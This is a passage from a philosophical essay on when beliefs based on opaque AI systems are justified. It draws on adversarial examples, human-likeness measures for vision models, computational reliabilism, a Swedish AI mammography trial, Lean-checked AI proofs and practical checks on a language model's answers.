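The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that these patterns could be artefacts, a possibility overlooked in the dispute over whether they are real or noise. An artefact is a regular, repeatable effect of how an instrument interacts with the world. A horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. Someone who doesn't know why may conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to calculate the train's speed. Networks may likewise create patterns while processing an image, and these could be useful or misleading depending on whether we understand them.

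Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle. People project "green" and not "grue", and W. V. Quine suggested that evolution made certain features stand out to us because following them helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the features we find natural. But Quine also expected mature sciences to replace them with whatever predicted better, and his argument doesn't show that features we can't see predict badly. Many birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

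A reliabilist can accept Quine's defence of our natural preferences, since it appeals to their success. The defence doesn't make those preferences the standard of justified belief, and it leaves open that a network could improve on them.

Buckner recommends looking for the same pattern with many different methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in others. Crawford and colleagues partly did this with four extra networks, but these shared a design and training procedure with the first, so they would probably share its artefacts too. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one network design also fool others. This is better evidence, though all the designs were neural networks trained on similar data.

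An artefact can be a good basis for belief. If a camera leaves a faint mark on every photograph of a deer, perhaps because it adjusts to forest light, a network that uses the mark to identify deer will be reliable as long as people keep using that camera. A reliabilist needs to know how widely a pattern holds, and whether it comes from the animal or the equipment matters mainly as evidence of that.

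### Why a good test score can mislead

Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the labels. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. The usual test can't show whether the network relies on patterns that would fail on images from elsewhere, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same patterns.

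Suppose a faint pattern gives the right label for 95 percent of ordinary photographs, and visible shape for 90 percent. If someone tampers with a photograph, the pattern is right only 5 percent of the time, while shape is still right 90 percent of the time.

| Photographs with tampering | Network that uses the pattern | Network that uses shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 94% | 90% |
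| 1 in 5 | 77% | 90% |
| All | 5% | 90% |

The network that uses the pattern is more accurate than the more human-like network as long as tampering affects fewer than about one photograph in 18. For a reliabilist, its beliefs may therefore be better justified if the relevant situations are ordinary photographs, but much worse justified if they include many attacks. Even a low rate of tampering can matter, because attackers don't choose images at random. Altering a single stop sign can cause an accident without noticeably affecting a car's average accuracy.

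A sentimentalist should first ask, as with the edges of fields, whether the same data would persuade a person to treat invisible specks as a sign of deer. Someone who could measure the specks and found that they appeared with deer in thousands of photographs would come to expect the same pattern in similar photographs. They would be much less ready to expect it in photographs that had been tampered with or taken with another camera, because our background beliefs about animals give us no reason to think that specks and deer belong together. So human priors can support relying on the pattern in ordinary photographs and also give us reason to be wary of it elsewhere.

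If the specks are also reliable cues in the new places, the two accounts conflict over whether the network's beliefs are justified, as they did for the more accurate harvest model.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making networks robust and understandable will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". One way is to train a network on altered images, so that it learns to ignore patterns that a small change can reverse. In their mathematical analysis, this training acts like a prior over features, and it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Like Christiano, they want human priors for a practical reason. Attackers try to make changes that people won't notice, so a network that relies on the features people use is harder to fool.

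### Do better models become more like us?

A simple way to compare a model with people is to check whether they get the same images wrong. Two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of images even if their errors are unrelated, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes the standard measure, error consistency, which corrects for this chance agreement. If the two observers agree on 91 percent of images, halfway between 82 and 100 percent, their error consistency is 0.5.

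*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) applied this measure to 45 vision models in tests of grouping separate shapes and colours into wholes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human participants, but only four of those matched people's errors as well as people matched one another's. The other 30 reached a median of 78 percent of that level. How a model had learned mattered more than its class. SigLIP and CLIP both learn by matching pictures with text, but CLIP was about as accurate as people and shared nearly as many of their errors as another person would, while SigLIP was more accurate and shared few.

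Most of the accurate models differ from people and are more reliable than they are on these tests. The tests don't show whether the models or people would do better on unfamiliar images. A model's failures are easier to predict when it makes the same errors as people, but a reliabilist wouldn't count that similarity as a virtue in itself.

Other measures of resemblance can be misleading. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* warns that the usual measure of the preference for shape over texture ignores images where a model chooses neither. A network that chose shape on 96 images, chose texture on four and gave nonsense answers to 900 more would get the same score as a person.

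Size alone doesn't seem to make models match people. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that models did badly at joining fragments of an outline into an object the way people do, and that their bias towards joining them grew with the amount of training data. The paper suggests that the kind of data may matter too, because photographers prefer clear views, whereas in daily life we constantly see things that are partly hidden. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks trained on a child's "visual diet" rely more on shape.

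Some models have the opposite problem and rely on background knowledge even when the input contradicts it. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models on software diagrams whose arrows contradicted background knowledge. Such a diagram might show, for example, that every animal is a kind of dog. On one set of reversed diagrams, larger versions of Qwen3 did better than smaller ones, while larger versions of InternVL3.5 did worse. On a harder set, most of the larger open models did worse than versions with only 2 billion parameters. People share the background knowledge involved here, and it is usually correct. It makes the models unreliable only where a diagram departs from it, but those are the cases in which someone would need to read the diagram.

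Training can push a model towards human answers or correct ones. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on people's responses in a task where they had to work out a hidden rule. The model then predicted how other people's answers would change as they learned, and did so better than the best Bayesian models designed for the purpose. Another version, fine-tuned on the correct answers, was more accurate at the task but matched people's answers poorly.

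## Relying on systems whose reasoning nobody can follow

A user who can't follow a model's reasoning can still know that it is right more often than people. The question of whether she is then justified in believing its answers predates neural networks, since psychologists have been comparing experts with simple formulas since the 1950s.

### Formulas that outpredict experts

Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, call these formulas statistical prediction rules. One, devised by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, distinguishes psychosis from neurosis. It adds three of a patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, subtracts two others and diagnoses psychosis if the result is 45 or more. In a test on 861 patients, the rule was right 70 percent of the time. The 29 clinicians who worked from the same questionnaires were right between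 55 and 67 percent of the time.

Anyone can do the sum, but it is not much like how a thoughtful clinician thinks about a patient. Bishop and Trout still recommend using such rules. They hold that good reasoning means putting our limited effort into reliable methods for problems that matter, and they distrust testing theories of justification against philosophers' intuitions.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described an obvious exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, it seems sensible to overrule the formula. However, experts who are free to do so tend to see too many such exceptions, and they usually end up less accurate than the formula alone.

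A sentimentalist can also approve of using Goldberg's rule, since people ordinarily trust whatever has a good record. The two accounts are more likely to disagree about users who don't know a system's record or have been misled about it.

### Computational reliabilism

Goldberg's rule uses five numbers, whereas a deep network may use billions, and nobody can trace how the network combines them. Many philosophers and computer scientists therefore want networks to be transparent, so that users can see how an answer came about. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) argues that users don't need this transparency. On Durán's view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. The system includes the practices of the people who build and use the software. It is reliable if it would usually give correct outputs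 over an appropriate range of cases, which is different from having given correct outputs in the past.

Durán proposes three kinds of indicator that a system is reliable:

1. Technical performance, which covers error rates, validation against independent data, and whether similar methods have worked before.
2. Scientific practice, which covers the expertise that went into the system and the established theories and concepts it uses.
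3. Social assessment, which covers attempts to replicate the outputs, and debate about whether they fit what scientists already accept.

We trust a microscope for similar reasons. Its design follows the laws of optics, the observer knows how to use it, and other scientists can dispute what the observer reports.

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known relationships between drugs, genes and diseases. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán would ask whether the search method had worked before, whether it incorporated sound biology, and how the result stood up to criticism, while someone who demanded transparency would ask how the software arrived at baricitinib. Another scientist did criticize the result, warning that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems, and the researchers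 largely accepted the warning.

No single indicator is decisive. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from others by their faces. Given a random photograph from each group, it could tell which was which about 95 percent of the time. When they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had not simply memorized the photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that anyone would be justified in believing its outputs. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about crime. Looking inside it would show only which facial features it used, not whether they have anything to do with crime.

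A strict reliabilist can't reject the network just because its method is strange. If it classified 95 percent of new people correctly, beliefs based on it would be reliable. The indicators are more convincing as evidence about whether it would be that accurate. Nothing we know about faces or crime suggests that the pattern would hold outside those photographs, and Durán also doubts that it would hold in a larger and more diverse collection.

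But Durán also treats the second and third kinds of indicator as necessary for reliability. The imaginary model that predicts harvests from the edges of fields would then not count as reliable, even though it is right 90 percent of the time, because its method fits no accepted theory. Accepted science differs from human priors because it has had to survive tests, but requiring a system to fit it could still exclude an accurate system that nobody can make sense of, much as sentimentalism would.

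### Why critics want more than reliability

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, agree with much of this. They see no reason to demand more of a network than of an expert birdwatcher, who can identify a flycatcher without being able to say exactly how. They think that people who rely on machine learning are already reliabilists, whether or not they know the word. But they object that accuracy is not enough when a decision greatly affects someone's life. When a judge uses a risk score to help decide whether to release a prisoner, the prisoner should be able to challenge the score and somebody should be answerable for it, neither of which is guaranteed by the score's accuracy.

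This is mainly a moral objection, but being able to challenge a score also makes beliefs more accurate. The prisoner may have a new job or a serious illness, and a judge who hears about it has evidence that the model lacked. Meehl's example of such evidence was a broken leg. The difficulty is to let it in without letting the judge treat every case as an exception.

A similar debate took place in medical ethics after Durán and Karin Jongsma defended the use of opaque algorithms in 2021. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) replied that a clinician might be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy, though they added that justified belief and justified action are not always easy to separate in medicine. Abhishek Mishra took the reliabilist side in the same journal, arguing that a worrying feature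 glimpsed in a model's workings matters only if it leads to errors in practice.

One of Durán's examples shows that acting on a true prediction can be dangerous. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was accurate for the patients in its data because hospitals had treated them differently from other patients. If a hospital relied on the prediction to send asthmatics home, it would take away the care that had made the prediction true, and the network's past reliability would not show that it was reliable for these patients.

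Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that the usual explanations of a network's decisions would help. Suppose a bank's network refuses Steve a loan. A popular method called LIME fits a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour around Steve's case, and the bank tells him that a higher income would have got him the loan. But the formula is accurate only for cases close to Steve's, so another applicant would get a different one. Steve has learned a possible rationalization of the decision but still doesn't know how the network made it.

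Babic and colleagues suggest asking instead whether good reasons support the decision. Similarly, an appeal court examines a judge's stated reasons without trying to find out what really moved the judge. Understanding a system isn't enough to justify relying on it. A simple program for allocating donated organs could be completely transparent and still penalize patients who drive red sports cars. We rightly trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because institutions we have reason to trust have tested it extensively.

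On one account, we can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. Justifiability here concerns how the benefits and harms of using the model are distributed. It can't replace reliability, because a fair rule for giving kidneys to the sickest patients does little good if the model can't identify them.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* uses a real attempt to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays to raise a problem about belief itself. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders. A network could therefore classify the images well partly by using that space. It also did well in testing, because the test images came from the same two collections.

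The paper argues that we should trust a model only if we are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct, and that knowledge requires more than justified true belief. If a stopped clock shows 8:14 and you happen to look at it at 8:14, you believe the right time but don't know it, because you could easily have looked a minute later and been wrong. A belief is *safe* if it is true in all the similar situations in which you would hold it. To test whether a network's outputs were safe in this sense, researchers combined images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients, and the network did worse on these images.

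Safety doesn't require a network to ignore everything irrelevant. Suppose that x is 1 if a patient is infected and 0 if not, and that y is 1 if there is space above the shoulders. A model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports an infection if z is greater than 0.5. For an infected patient, z is 1 or 1.3, and for an uninfected patient it is always 0. An explanation of the model would correctly mention the shoulders, but they never change the answer. So an odd explanation is a reason to run more tests, not proof that the model is unsafe.

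Whether the network's diagnoses are safe also depends on where it is used. If it mistakes SARS for COVID-19, that hardly matters in a hospital where SARS is almost unknown. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct COVID-19 diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. The safety condition therefore still requires deciding which situations are similar enough to count, a problem reliabilists already had.

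The doctors who first used such a network would have been in much the same position as Renée, the demon's victim. They had excellent test results and no reason to suspect the images. If the network fails at their hospital, a simple reliabilist must say that the doctors' beliefs were unjustified from the start. A sentimentalist can say that the doctors were justified until they found out about the shoulders, because they relied on a good record, as any sensible person would. This is the more natural verdict on the doctors, though the reliabilist identifies what was wrong with the diagnoses.

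### Trust between scientists

Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so many philosophers think science depends on trust. They distinguish trust from reliance, because we can be betrayed by a colleague who invents data but only disappointed by a broken thermometer. A scientist can use an instrument she doesn't understand as long as somebody else understands it and can answer for it.

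Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that a deep network's calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to grasp. For example, researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster, and they could reproduce the effect but not fully explain it. Koskinen accepts that testing can show when we may rely on networks, but objects that an earlier version of computational reliabilism, by Durán and Nico Formanek, doesn't distinguish reliance from trust or identify who is responsible.

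The researchers who run a clinical trial of a network can, however, take responsibility for the trial's results without understanding the network. Nobody can take responsibility for features of the network that nobody chose, such as which kinds of tumour it tends to miss. This is a serious problem when mistakes hurt people, but it doesn't show that beliefs based on the network are unjustified. A sailor who navigates by the stars can have justified beliefs about the ship's position even though nobody is responsible for the stars.

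### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assessed the risk first. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists with their decisions.

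*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. It counts the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates. The other figures in the table follow from these and the specificity, which was 98.5 percent in both groups.

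| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 15 | 15 |

Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the comparison doesn't depend on knowing how the software works. Screening with AI had higher sensitivity and found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial's main conclusion was only that screening with AI is no worse than standard screening at preventing interval cancers.

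The table also shows why a single success rate can mislead. With AI, the screening result was correct for about 98.4 percent of women. A rule that told every woman she was healthy would have been correct for 99.2 percent, because so few have cancer. We therefore have to assess clear results and callbacks separately. A woman can be very confident in a clear result, since about 99.8 percent of clear results were followed by no interval cancer. But only about 30 percent of the women called back had cancer, so a woman who is called back has good reason to take the next test but not to conclude that she is ill.

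Strictly, the trial supports these beliefs only about women like the participants, who attended routine screening in Sweden and had a median age of about 54, according to Gommers and colleagues. It didn't include women who saw a doctor because they had found a lump. Among participants with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it. AI raised sensitivity more for these women than for participants overall, but a clear result should still reassure them a little less than it reassures other participants.

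The trial also tested radiologists working with software rather than software alone. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared software alone with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish mammograms. At one setting, the software detected 1,292 cancers and the radiologists detected 1,291, but the two sets differed. The software detected 126 cancers that standard screening had missed, and the first radiologists detected 39. This helps explain why radiologists and software might do better together.

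A change of setting can reverse the benefit. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. AI support reduced the share of cancers they detected from 81 to 75 percent, but it also greatly reduced false alarms. The researchers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Smart and colleagues recommend checking regularly that a model still suits the population it is used on, and a hospital would have to do this whenever its patients, scanners or software changed.

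### Proofs that only software has checked

A trial shows how often a system is right, but in mathematics people can sometimes check a particular answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 45 percent came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of these had Lean code.

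*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert and makes such checks possible. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A then B". Checking a step takes no insight, so a fairly simple program can do it. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes a small trusted core, the kernel, and notes that users can also export a proof and check it with other software.

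Software can translate proofs into a form that a computer can check much faster than people can. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that translating a 166-page OpenAI paper into Lean by hand would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI had a checked version in 17 hours. Software can also find proofs. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) reports that a tool from the company Axiom has in some cases solved an open research problem on its own, producing a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. Human mathematicians then add a readable explanation.

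Goldman noticed that small risks of error add up over a long chain of reasoning. A reader who misjudges one step in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of checking 10,000 steps without a mistake, and almost no chance of checking 100,000. A kernel with no faults gets every step right, so a longer proof adds no risk. A faulty kernel might accept a false theorem, and Xena mentions that Lean has had a bug of this kind. Checking the proof with a second, independently written program makes such a fault much less likely to go unnoticed.

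A more ordinary danger is that the software has checked a different theorem from the one the user cares about. Xena, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using software to confirm that the proofs match them, but someone still has to read and understand the statements.

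If the statement is right and the kernel is sound, a reliabilist should be satisfied, because believing what the software has checked hardly ever leads to a false belief. A sentimentalist has reason to be satisfied too. Berry objected to leaping from the axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem because people don't find that step obvious. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in September 2026. The proof proceeds by small steps of a kind people accept, so it meets the human standard for a proof even though software wrote it.

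The user hasn't followed the steps herself. She believes the theorem because the software has a good record, much as she believes a calculator. Her belief can be justified on both accounts. So could her belief in an AI that only announced which theorems were true, if it had never been wrong. But on Berry's view, she would then have a trustworthy source and no proof to point to.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes accepting a reliable answer from understanding why it is correct. A person can accept that there are different sizes of infinity because mathematicians have proved it, or she can understand the proof. Hila calls this understanding reflective justification and argues that a community needs it to establish and improve its knowledge. Nobody can understand everything, so we rely on one another, as commuters rely on the engineers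 who designed a bridge. But this works only if people do their share of the understanding. If reliable answers make understanding seem unnecessary, fewer people will be able to find mistakes or revise the community's standards.

Hila also claims that language models only pass on what people have already worked out. That claim no longer holds, because the proofs of 2026 settled problems that nobody had solved. Those proofs make the worry about understanding more pressing, since a community could now have a checked proof that none of its members understands. Its members would be justified in believing the theorem but might not know why it is true or how to use the proof's idea elsewhere. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI's help but warn that formalizing all of mathematics as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

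### When there is no independent test

Most people who consult a language model have no clinical trial or proof checker to test its answers against. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model whether she can deduct the cost of a van from her taxes, and it says yes. If the model is reliable about tax, a simple reliabilist would call her belief justified even if she has never checked the model's reliability. Anyone who thinks Norman should have questioned his clairvoyance will want her to do more than take the model's word.

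She can often check the answer instead of the model. Finding the right rule among thousands of pages is hard, but reading it once the model has found it may take only a minute. She has to read the rule itself, since the model could misquote it.

She can also ask questions to which she already knows the answers. If the model answers 30 of them without a mistake, she can use the formula from learning theory to put its error rate below 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it answers 300 without a mistake, the limit falls to 1 percent. This works only if her questions are a fair sample of the ones she will ask later, so 30 easy questions about sales tax would not be enough to estimate its error rate on questions about vans.

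Another test is to change the question slightly, as the researchers did with the X-rays. The answer shouldn't change if she gives the shop a different name, but it may need to if she also uses the van for family holidays. A model that gets this wrong isn't responding to the facts that matter. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently mistaken.

Asking the model whether it is sure adds little unless the user knows how often it is right when it reports being sure. Otherwise the user is like Roxanne, who tested her fuel gauge by reading it again. Consulting a second model is more useful, but perhaps not by much. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1 percent. If they learned from the same texts and half of each model's errors are shared, both will be wrong on at least 5 percent.

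None of these checks would help much with a forecast of the tax rules in 2050. She can't look up the answer, and a good record on current rules is weak evidence that the model can predict how governments will change them. Unless the model gives her evidence she can assess herself, its forecast shouldn't change her view much.
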